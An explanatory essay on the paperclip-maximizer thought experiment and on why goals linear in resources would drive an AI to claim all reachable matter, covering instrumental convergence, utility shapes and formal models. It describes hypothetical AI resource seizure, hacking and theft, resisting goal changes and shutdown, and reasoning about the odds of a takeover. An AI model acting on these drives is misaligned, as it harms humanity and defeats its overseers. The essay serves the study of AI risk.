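# Maximizer goals that are linear in matter and energy, and why they would claim the whole reachable universe

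## The paperclip maximizer and the ideas needed to follow the argument

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only aim is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It is a thought experiment about what a very capable machine would do with a simple goal that has no upper limit. Most writers who use the example cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The machine in it is a superintelligence, by which Bostrom means a mind far better than the ablest people at nearly everything, from doing original science to judging wisely and dealing with others. (Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does not qualify, since it was good at one thing only.)

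Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips twice. The first mention illustrates how varied a machine's motives could be. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to rebel, or it might have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist with all its might any attempt to change it. The second mention is the story that became famous, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. The finished system has the goal of making paperclips, and it starts turning first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

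The machine endangers people because their bodies and their planet consist of matter it could turn into paperclips, though neither it nor anyone else in the story is malicious. Nobody stops it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that the first superintelligence would have no rivals, because it would plan better than its opponents and could develop technologies they lack, such as advanced weapons and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find.

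Getting from the wish for paperclips to the dismantled planet takes several assumptions, and most of them have names.

### Goals, utility and maximizers

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve its goals. Saying that such an agent "wants" paperclips means that its choices follow this pattern, whether or not it feels anything.

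A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of exercise. People asked why it is good to exercise regularly will probably mention health, and if asked what is good about health, they may reply that being healthy just is a good way to be. A chain of reasons has to end somewhere, and it ends at a final goal. Philosophers mostly draw this distinction to find out what really is good. In discussions of AI, a final goal is whatever the agent in fact pursues for its own sake, whether or not it is worth pursuing. For the paperclip maximizer, paperclips are the final goal, and steel, electricity and factories are instrumental goals.

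A paperclip maximizer gathers steel to make paperclips and needs no separate desire for resources. *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI, gives the example of a plane full of people with tickets. It would be odd to infer that the passengers enjoy buying tickets, since they bought them to get somewhere else. A separate desire for resources could even lead the maximizer to hoard steel that it could have made into clips. The maximizer also wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory for the metal, at least until the factory had made all the clips it was going to make.

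Theorists use a utility function to describe precisely what an agent would choose. The function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. These preferences can be selfish, altruistic or about something else, such as the number of paperclips. Decision theorists today mostly use "utility" as a measure of preference, though Bentham and Mill meant pleasure by it.

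Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will bring about, so they also need a way to compare gambles. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent takes the action. In symbols,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where A is the action, the sum runs over all outcomes o, P is probability and U is utility.

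The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 60 per cent. Walking dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella leads to the encumbered walk whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

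If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference stays the same, with free hands best, encumbered next and wet worst. But leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it behind. A utility function therefore carries more information than a ranking, because the sizes of the gaps between outcomes determine which risks are worth taking. The choice of scale does not matter, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes a decision.

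Utility is also distinct from how much an agent has. Daniel Bernoulli's classic illustration, from 1738, is a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, so a rich man does well to buy the ticket, but a pauper does not, because the first ducats are worth far more to him than later ones. How utility rises with quantity depends on the agent, and the theory doesn't require each extra ducat or paperclip to add as much utility as the last.

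In *Paperclip maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the agent's utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One clip that survives for an hour is then worth as much as sixty clips that each survive for a minute. If the agent instead counted paperclips manufactured, as in a literal reading of Bostrom's 2003 phrase, it could improve its score by melting down old clips and making new ones from the same steel. An agent with Yudkowsky's goal would have no reason to do that, and would have some reason to guard the clips it had.

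A maximizer is an agent that always picks the available action with the highest expected utility. If one plan gives a 90 per cent chance of 1,000 paperclips and otherwise none, and another gives 800 for certain, the paperclip maximizer takes the gamble, because 0.9 × 1,000 is 900. If it already has a trillion clips and can make one more without losing any, it does so, and there is no number at which it would stop. As Yudkowsky defines it, the agent need only prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips, so it does not need perfect foresight or unlimited computing power.

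The term "maximizer" describes how an agent chooses, but not what it values. As Tarsney points out, maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. A machine whose utility function assigns 1 to a clean kitchen and 0 to a dirty one is also a maximizer, but its utility can never exceed 1. The trouble in Bostrom's story comes from combining maximization with a quantity that can keep growing, the number of paperclips.

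### Any goal, and similar plans

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a machine clever enough to take planets apart would not necessarily see that paperclips are a silly thing to want. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist, including a brilliant one that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. The exceptions are at the edges, where a very dim system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

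Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Some philosophers require more than this of a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept this, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

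Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses a thought experiment to make the thesis plausible. Suppose aliens came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip that people made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would compare methods and get to work, and they would still remember to eat. All of this is reasoning about facts, such as how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and those facts are the same for someone who is paid for paperclips and someone who simply wants them. So if the paid planner is possible, a mind that does the same planning just because it wants paperclips should be possible too.

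The thesis is about which minds could exist, and it does not imply that anyone will build a paperclip maximizer or want to. It equally allows for a superintelligence that is kind. It rules out the idea that if programmers got the goal badly wrong, the machine would correct it to something decent simply because it was intelligent.

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if it could want almost anything, because agents with very different ends often need the same means. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain instrumental goals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. LessWrong gives the example of two factories, one making diamonds and the other paperclips. Their products might have nothing in common, since a diamond need not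 contain any iron, but both need an efficient way to move energy from one place to another, and the best method is probably much the same for both.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) describes a chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. This harmless-sounding goal gives the robot a reason to break into computers, for the computing power to run its algorithms, and to rob banks, for the money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it wins no games while unplugged. Nothing in its utility function counts against any of this. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge.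 Most people file a tax return because it helps them avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Convergence also explains why the machine in Bostrom's story resists attempts to change its goal. Yudkowsky compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse because he can foresee the killings and opposes them now. If programmers proposed to make a paperclip maximizer love humanity instead, it would predict fewer paperclips, and its present goal would give it a reason to refuse. That goal also gives it a reason to stay in existence and acquire better technology, which Bostrom lists as convergent goals along with acquiring resources.

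The thesis covers a wide range of goals, but not all of them. An agent that wants paperclips made without superconductors has no use for superconductors, even if other agents find them useful. A means can also be better than doing nothing but worse than the alternatives. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco will get a traveller there, but so will a $400 one. According to LessWrong, to show that acquiring resources is convergent, one has to show that for most goals, no plan that avoids acquiring them would do better.

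### What counts as a resource

Omohundro lists space, time, matter and free energy as the basic physical resources. Free energy is energy that can do work. The air in a room holds plenty of heat, but that heat can't drive an engine if everything around it is equally warm. Writers on this subject sometimes use the term "negentropy", which roughly measures how far a system is from this kind of equilibrium. A single paperclip needs all four resources: a little metal, some energy to shape it, space to occupy and time to exist.

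Other things that people call resources depend on these physical ones. Computing power requires matter arranged into machines and energy to run them. Money and influence are useful to an agent that lives among people who respect them, mostly as ways to get those people to hand over or rearrange physical things. Bostrom concentrates on physical resources because an agent with mature technology could use them for almost any purpose. For example, someone who wants happy minds has little use for rock until it can be made into computers that run those minds.

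The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization or agent starting from Earth could ever use. LessWrong's *Cosmic endowment* describes it as the stars that probes leaving present-day Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries those stars out of range. EA Forum's *Universe's resources* describes it as what is accessible to humanity. A paperclip maximizer built on Earth would draw on the same matter and energy.

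### Two questions

Instrumental convergence alone does not show that a goal defined by counting things implies wanting everything within reach. Someone training for a marathon needs shoes and may find a second pair useful, but a warehouse of shoes would not help with the race. Many goals create a use for some resources, or for more than one has now. Having a use for all of them is a much stronger condition, because the next tonne of matter must be worth fetching however many tonnes have already been collected and however far away it is. Whether a counting goal meets that condition depends on the shape of its utility function and on the resources needed to fetch the matter.

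In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out Joe Carlsmith's leading version of the case for catastrophic risk from AI. According to this argument, by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some agents with wrong goals will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, which will be an existential catastrophe.

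This chain of reasoning does not involve paperclips or any other particular final goal. It relies largely on instrumental convergence. Power helps with many different goals, so misaligned agents might seek it. Useful goals that power would not help with are hard to find, which is part of why alignment looks difficult. But Thorstad observes that the argument also needs a claim about degree, namely that the agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. A goal with no limit is one obvious reason an agent might go that far.

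Tarsney describes several ways in which a superhuman agent that values power could bring about a catastrophe. Its final goal might itself be ruinous for humanity, such as converting all matter in the solar system into paperclips. But humanity's loss of power could be a catastrophe whatever the agent did with that power, and the agent might also wipe people out or enslave them so that they could never threaten its position. An agent with only a small project to protect could have reasons to do either, even if it had no use for the distant stars.

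## What makes a goal linear in resources

How much use an agent has for a distant star depends on how much its utility would rise if it had one. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an essay on LessWrong, handles this with a utility function defined over resources: for any quantity, it gives the score of the best outcome the agent could reach with that much. Call the quantity R and the score U(R). A goal is linear in resources if

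U(R) = kR,

where k is a positive constant. Twice the matter and energy then gives twice the value. The marginal value of resources, meaning what a small further amount adds, is k whether the agent owns one shipment of steel or a thousand star systems.

For a paperclip maximizer, k combines two conversions, from steel to clips and from clips to utility. If a tonne of steel makes a million clips and each clip adds 1 to the agent's utility, then k is a million per tonne. Both conversions have to stay constant for utility to be linear in steel. Utility would grow more slowly than the steel supply if the agent valued each new clip less than the last, or if each new clip took more steel to make.

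At the scale of factories, paperclips do get harder or easier to make, because good ore runs out and a second factory takes less work to design than the first. In an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take this up and ask how the greatest achievable value grows with resources. They treat total utilitarianism, the view that a world's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, as a standard example of a linear view, even though practical obstacles make returns rise or fall at some scales. They reason that the universe is about the same everywhere at large enough scales, so a second region of a thousand galaxies should hold about as much of anything as the first.

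An agent with a linear goal can also value the universe in pieces. Each region of space and time adds its own amount to the total, regardless of what the other regions contain. To a paperclip maximizer, a galaxy full of paperclips is worth the same whether the galaxy next to it is full or empty.

### Aggregative, unbounded, insatiable, risk-neutral

People often use these four words as if they meant "linear", and a goal can have any of the four properties without being linear.

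An aggregative goal is one whose value is a sum over separate items, wherever and whenever they exist. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an exact version for theories that rank populations. If X(w) is the number of individuals at welfare level w, an additive theory can write the value of the population X as

V(X) = Σ X(w) f(w),

where f(w) is what one individual at that level contributes. Doubling the number of individuals at every level doubles the value. That makes the goal linear in the number of items, but it is linear in resources only if the items go on costing about the same. A collector who wants one specimen of every beetle species has an aggregative goal too. The last few species cost far more to find than the first few, and after that there are no more to collect.

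A goal is unbounded if its value has no upper limit. The logarithm of R is unbounded, but it grows more and more slowly as R increases, so an agent with an unbounded goal can still have very little reason to acquire another galaxy.

Insatiability is an even weaker condition, since an insatiable agent need only prefer more resources to fewer, by however small a margin. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, a LessWrong post about common arguments for fearing utility maximizers, distinguishes two traits that are easily confused. A "scope-unbounded" agent cares about the long-term future and reshapes the world to suit its goal at the expense of everything else. For a "resource-hungry" agent, the returns to further resources never fall quite to zero. The post's example of a resource-hungry agent is one that cares only about one particular house. It always prefers to have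 more power, but the millionth guard adds much less protection than the first.

A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its average payoff. An expected utility maximizer with a linear goal is risk-neutral, so it values a 50% chance of two galaxies exactly as much as one galaxy for certain. But some other decision theories allow extra weight for a gamble's worse outcomes, and an agent that followed one of them could value every paperclip equally and still turn down a fair bet.

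### The value of the next planet

To see how far apart these goals are, it helps to put a logarithmic goal and a saturating goal beside a linear one.

With a logarithmic goal, U(R) = ln R, every doubling of resources is worth the same. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives the example that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal value is 1/R, so an agent with a thousand times the resources gets a thousandth of the value from the next unit.

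A saturating goal approaches a ceiling. Many goals of the form "make sure X is done" work like this, because once X is done, extra resources can only raise the probability that it really is done and stays done. Suppose a machine wants a certain car to be red. Suppose also that each further quantity s of resources, spent on inspectors, guards and spare paint, removes about 63 per cent of whatever chance of failure remains. The chance of failure is then e^(−R/s), where e is the constant 2.718, and

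U(R) = 1 − e^(−R/s).

The probability of success is 63 per cent with resources of s, 86 per cent with 2s and 99.995 per cent with 10s.

The table shows the value of a little more matter to agents that already have different amounts. Each column is scaled so that this value is 1 for an agent with one planet. Matter is measured in Earth masses, and every star is assumed to have the mass of the Sun, which is 333,000 Earths. MacAskill estimates that the affectable universe, the region that a signal sent from Earth now could ever reach, contains 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars, or 500 billion stars per galaxy.

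| Resources already held | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating, s = one planet | Saturating, s = one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One star | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | practically 0 | just under 1 |
| One galaxy | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | practically 0 | 0.37 |
| 20 billion galaxies | 1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | practically 0 | practically 0 |

For the machine with the car, the value of a little more matter is far smaller than "practically 0" suggests. Once the machine holds one star, that value is a decimal point followed by roughly 145,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. It is still greater than zero, so the machine is insatiable in the strict sense.

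The logarithmic agent always wants more, and its utility has no ceiling, but its second planet added about 14 billion times as much utility as one more galaxy would add to the 20 billion. The galaxies together still add a lot, since growing from one planet to one galaxy raises ln R by about 40, and growing from one galaxy to 20 billion raises it by a further 24. So a logarithmic agent could have a real reason to expand across the universe if the whole expansion required few resources, but it would have hardly any reason to mind losing a particular galaxy along the way.

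A saturating goal can be hard to tell from a linear one. An agent with the saturating goal in the last column values its thousandth star almost exactly as much as its first, so anyone who watched it collect a thousand stars would probably call its goal linear. Any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. MacAskill uses this to argue that some moral views with a ceiling on value behave like linear ones, because everything people could affect may be a tiny part of a very large universe.

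An agent's choices at small stakes reveal little about how it would choose if the stakes were as large as a galaxy. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems so that extra resources matter less and less to them, gives an example using the same saturating curve, with s equal to a million dollars. For stakes of around $1,000, the AI is nearly risk-neutral and values $1,000 for certain about as much as a 50 per cent chance of $2,001. Yet it would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $3.94 million to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe.

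A goal can also be convex, so that each unit is worth more than the last. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a hypothetical machine whose utility doubles with every unit it gains. But it also gives a general reason to expect most agents to be concave, with each unit worth less than the last: an agent does the best thing it can first, and the best things tend to run out.

### Goals that are hard to classify

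The goal of calculating digits of pi is close to linear if the agent scores a point for each digit it works out and stores. Every digit takes the same amount of memory, and known methods need only slightly more than twice the computing to produce twice as many digits. If the agent just wants to know the trillionth digit, its utility follows the saturating curve, because once it has the answer, more computers only help it check.

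The goal of making the largest single paperclip is not aggregative, since a thousand small clips score no better than one. If "largest" means heaviest, doubling the steel doubles the score, so the goal is linear at first. If it means longest, and the clip keeps its proportions, doubling the steel adds only 26 per cent, because length grows with the cube root of mass. In either case, the clip would collapse into a ball under its own gravity long before it reached the size of a star.

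"A fixed share of the universe" could mean at least three things. An agent that wants a tenth of the matter in the affectable universe has a use for two billion galaxies and none for the next one, so its goal is satiable without being modest. An agent that wants as large a share as possible has U = R/T, where T is the total, and that is linear. If it cares about its share of what agents own, and its rivals own Q, then U = R/(R + Q), which levels off as the rivals become insignificant. (This agent also gains whenever a rival loses something, even if it gets none of the loot.)

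A limit in time or space changes which resources are useful to a goal, but the goal may still be linear in those resources. For example, a maximizer that counts only the paperclips made this year values each of those clips equally and has a use for all the matter it can turn into clips by 31 December. Other star systems are worthless to it because even light takes more than four years to arrive from the nearest one.

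An agent that counts only paperclips on Earth could still use matter from elsewhere. It could bring iron from an asteroid to Earth and make clips from it. Eventually Earth would have no room for more clips. Even then, if the agent cares how long the clips last, as it would if its goal were measured in Yudkowsky's clip-seconds, it could use distant matter to protect them.

A goal of average happiness can be linear or saturating, depending on who else exists. In an otherwise empty universe, it gives no reason to create more than one blissful mind, since many equally blissful minds would have the same average. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the contrast with total happiness by imagining ten billion people with welfare 1. Someone could raise all of them to 2, or create any number of new people with welfare 1.5. A goal of total happiness favours creating people if there are enough of them. A goal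 of average happiness always favours raising the existing people, because adding people at 1.5 can't bring the average above 1.5.

Now add a large population that the agent can't affect. Suppose N minds exist whatever it does, with average happiness c, and it creates n more, each with happiness w. The new average is

c + (w − c) × n/(N + n).

Suppose a trillion minds (N) have an average welfare of 1 (c), and each new mind has a welfare of 2 (w). Creating a billion new minds raises the average by 0.000999, and creating two billion raises it by 0.001996, almost twice as much. While the new minds are a small minority, the goal is nearly linear in their number. Once they vastly outnumber the others, the average is close to 2 and creating more of them barely raises it. Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result, that average utilitarianism converges with a theory that adds up w − c for each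 new mind as the background population grows. They think the real background population is much larger than present-day humanity, partly because trillions of vertebrates have been alive at any time in Earth's recent history. Someone who prefers averages to avoid astronomical sums may therefore still end up with a goal that is close to a sum.

### Goals with several parts

Few known agents want just one thing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with many goals would still want everything, even if nearly all of those goals were easy to satisfy. The argument appears in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose scuba gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough air doesn't think about oxygen or stockpile canisters. The same person may also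 want to make the world better, which has no obvious stopping point, so their wants taken together have none either. Similarly, an AI might be able to meet most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, but a single open-ended goal would give it a use for the rest of the universe.

They also think a goal that looks finite can turn out to be endless. An agent that is never certain it has succeeded could use up galaxies for tiny gains in confidence. An agent that wants to protect something forever could keep building defences against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Even a superintelligence that wanted only to paint one car red could go on checking the colour and fortifying the garage. The messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be satisfied. If an AI had twenty goals, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being insatiable,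 there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one was.

A small formula shows what the argument gets right:

U(R) = min(R, 1) + eR.

Here e is a small positive weight, no longer the constant 2.718, and R is measured in planets. The term min(R, 1) rises until the agent has one planet and then stays at 1, while eR keeps rising slowly with R, without limit.

If the two parts can't use the same matter, the agent has to divide it. *Concave and convex altruism*, an EA Forum post about charitable spending, gives the rule: spend on the option with the best marginal return until another option beats it. The satiable part offers 1 per planet and the linear part offers e, so the satiable part gets the first planet and the linear part gets all the others. (The total is then 1 + e(R − 1). That differs from the formula only by the constant e once R is at least 1, so it makes no difference to what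 the agent does next.)

Let e be one millionth. The affectable universe holds about 3.3 × 10²⁷ planets' worth of matter by the table's estimate, and the satiable part takes one of them. The linear part contributes as much utility as the satiable part once the agent has a million planets' worth, which is about three Suns. On these numbers Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and a wish that seemed negligible on Earth determines how almost all the matter is used.

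*All About Concave and Convex Agents* guesses that human utility has diminishing returns to resources at first and then becomes linear at the extremes, where people have arranged their own surroundings to their liking and altruism takes over.

This division depends on the satiable part of the goal not being affected by what happens elsewhere. If that part required the night sky to stay as it is, it would conflict with the linear part over every star. *Stratified Utopia* makes a similar point about human values, which can share resources but might not have been able to.

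A larger gap in the argument is that an insatiable part need not be linear. If that part is e ln R instead of eR, and the risk or effort of fetching each further planet subtracts a small amount c from the agent's utility, the agent continues only while e/R is greater than c, so it stops when R reaches e/c. With e at one millionth and c at one trillionth, it stops at a million planets, about three Suns' worth of matter. A linear agent with the same e and c never stops, because every planet adds a millionth and subtracts only a trillionth. The claim that one unsatisfied preference is enough to make an agent want all the remaining resources holds for any insatiable goal if acquiring them takes no risk or effort. Otherwise, it depends on how much the goal values each additional planet as R grows.

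Spending resources on certainty and defence also brings diminishing returns. If each addition to the garage removes a fixed fraction of the remaining danger to the red car, the gains become tiny before the agent has used up one star, and even the slightest preference for saving effort would outweigh them. Defence against aliens supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better. An agent with no idea how strong an attacker might be could think each order of magnitude equally likely. Every tenfold increase in its defences would then add the same amount to its chance of holding out, which makes the goal logarithmic in resources until its defences match the strongest attacker it takes seriously. The agent would want far more than a garage, but each extra galaxy would still be worth less than the one before.

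The satisfied part can also continue to influence the agent. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. If its developers satisfy the easy motives, the AI is left with almost only the ambitious ones to act on, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But the AI could now lose what satisfies its easy motives, so it is much more averse to getting caught than a purely ambitious AI would be.

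Suppose an AI gets 0.9 of its greatest possible utility from motives that take few resources to satisfy, and the other 0.1 from the rest of the universe. If it tries to seize everything, it gets 1 with probability p and otherwise loses everything and gets 0. If it doesn't try, it keeps 0.9. It should therefore try only if p is above 90 per cent, whereas a purely linear agent with one planet would try at almost any odds.

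That result depends on the 0.1. In the formula with e at one millionth, the rest of the universe is worth more than 10²¹ times as much as the secure planet, so the agent would stake the planet on one chance in a billion trillion of winning the rest. The risk it will take depends on e multiplied by the total resources it could win. With e at 10⁻²⁸, the entire affectable universe would add only a third as much value as the first planet did.

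This matters for proposals to make AI systems content with little. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested building systems that people could satisfy with few resources, in case robustly safe ones proved infeasible. The machine that prefers a good chance of $3.94 million to an even chance of the universe is a recent version of this idea. But with a linear term added to its utility, however small the weight on that term, the machine would choose the even chance of a large enough universe.

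In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the reasoning about sums of preferences a simplification of something harder to convey, so their case doesn't rest on that arithmetic. They think that planning that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little and then stops. This is a prediction about what training and self-modification would produce, and it can't be tested with the utility functions here. The supplement's *Can we just make it lazy?* describes one way it could come true. A superintelligence that did just enough to finish its task and then stopped might find that the easiest way to finish was to build a harder-working mind and hand the task over, and it would have no particular reason to make that mind lazy too.

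## Why a linear goal implies wanting all reachable matter

Suppose an agent does have a linear goal, U(R) = kR, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Four premises lead from there to a claim on everything it can reach:

1. Every extra unit of matter or energy yields extra value.
2. The yield does not fall with the unit's distance, or with the date at which the agent gets it.
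3. Getting the unit costs less than the unit yields.
4. Nothing else the agent values forbids taking it.

An agent does best by taking every region within reach if, for each region, more matter and energy would add value, the region would provide more value than taking it uses up, and nothing forbids taking it. A linear goal guarantees the first condition, because each additional unit adds the same value however much the agent already has. If the goal is also aggregative, an item's value doesn't depend on where or when it exists. The other two conditions depend on the agent's technology, its rivals and its other values.

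If a region holds r units of resources and the agent has to spend c units to get them, taking the region changes the agent's utility by k(r − c). The agent should therefore take any region where r is greater than c, which is called the marginal rule. The rule doesn't depend on how much the agent already holds. Plentiful resources elsewhere may affect which region the agent takes first, but they are no reason to leave a region alone, because the agent can have both.

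When the result is certain and the agent uses up only the same kind of resources it gains, every insatiable agent follows this rule, since R + r − c is more than R whenever r exceeds c. Linearity makes a difference when the agent must take a risk or give up something other than resources. Suppose an agent could use half of what it owns on an expedition with a 60 per cent chance of bringing back as much as it owned at the start. A linear agent accepts, because it would end up with 1.1 times its original holdings on average. A logarithmic agent declines, because the expedition would lower its expected utility by 0.034.

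An early version of the rule appears in a 1990s email exchange, which *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Brown, 1999) quotes and continues. Billy Brown couldn't see a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not, and argued that if it were better off with people's atoms, "however slightly", everyone could be dead unless its makers had been wise enough to make it ethical. Brown answered that it would invent its own ethics long before then, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect this.

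Expansion takes little of the agent's own matter and energy because von Neumann probes can multiply as they go, so the agent doesn't have to equip a separate expedition for every star. If every probe made two successors, the 73rd generation would number nearly 10²², about one for each star in the affectable universe on MacAskill's estimate. The agent would have to supply only the first probe, however heavy it was and however much energy its launch took. Later probes use up some of the matter in the regions they reach, but a probe is small next to a planet.

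### Omohundro and Bostrom on resources

Omohundro set out his argument about drives in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). In his conference presentation, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he says in one sentence that a system can do better at almost any goal with more resources and has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Most of the talk explains why such a system would behave like a maximizer. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off. Competition removes irrational habits like this only when competitors are already exploiting them, but a self-improving machine could search itself for every such weakness and remove it. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that expects to meet no cunning bookmakers,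 or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent and saves some effort. It is therefore safer to assume that the agent maximizes than to infer this from its intelligence.

In his later paper, Omohundro adds that an agent has reason to hurry, because getting resources sooner lets it use them for longer and keep others from using them. But even an agent that could use more matter and is in a hurry to get it might not find it worthwhile to travel to another star.

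Bostrom observes that people acquire far more than they biologically need, largely for status, friends and influence. He argues that a superintelligence with no society to impress would still have reasons to acquire more than the computers needed to run its own mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. With mature technology, projects such as faster thought, new lives, backups and defences could easily use up more than a planet. The same technology would also make the matter very easy to obtain, since one successful self-copying probe could open up a large part of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of only marginal value to the agent.

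### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn this reasoning into mathematics. Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action changes the region's state and may consume resources or produce new ones. "Resources" here includes technology and the means of travel. A distant region, for instance, can be one where the agent has no influence until it has obtained and spent whatever the journey requires. After finitely many steps the agent halts, and its utility is

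U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the value the agent places on that state. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in, and it will then act there only to get something it can use elsewhere. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces more. Solar panels are the standard example, because they take energy to make but later produce more than that amount.

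Benson-Tilsen and Soares first prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. Another optimal strategy might still leave the region alone. Their second theorem adds the condition that a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a plan that scores more in the other regions than the agent could score there without drawing on this region. Every optimal strategy then extracts something from the region.

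The proof is short. A plan that extracts nothing from region i scores at most u elsewhere, and region i adds the same amount to the total whatever its final state. Any such plan therefore has a lower total than the plan that extracts resources from region i and scores more than u elsewhere. A third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by D, the agent still extracts resources from it as long as doing so raises its score elsewhere above u + D.

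These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. How much it takes depends on its utility function, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its utility is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region.

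Suppose there are two regions of four cells. The home region contains 0000 and has a weight of 1, and the other contains 1011 and has a weight of 0. If the agent leaves the other region alone, the best it can do is burn two cells at home and use the energy to flip the other two to 1, for a score of 2. If it burns all four cells in the other region, it can flip every cell at home and score 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, in general, the agent burns all, or all but one, of the cells in a region of zero weight, provided that the other regions started with at least as many 0s as this region has cells. In a region it cares about, it leaves at most one 0, and every other cell ends up as a 1 or is burned.

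A paperclip maximizer cares about every region, because a clip counts wherever it is. It resembles an agent in the Bit Universe that gives all regions the same positive weight, and it would turn each region's matter into clips or into the energy to make them. The theorem about indifference applies to a goal confined to one place, such as having as many paperclips as possible on Earth. An agent with that goal is indifferent to what happens on other planets and would value them only as resources for making clips on Earth.

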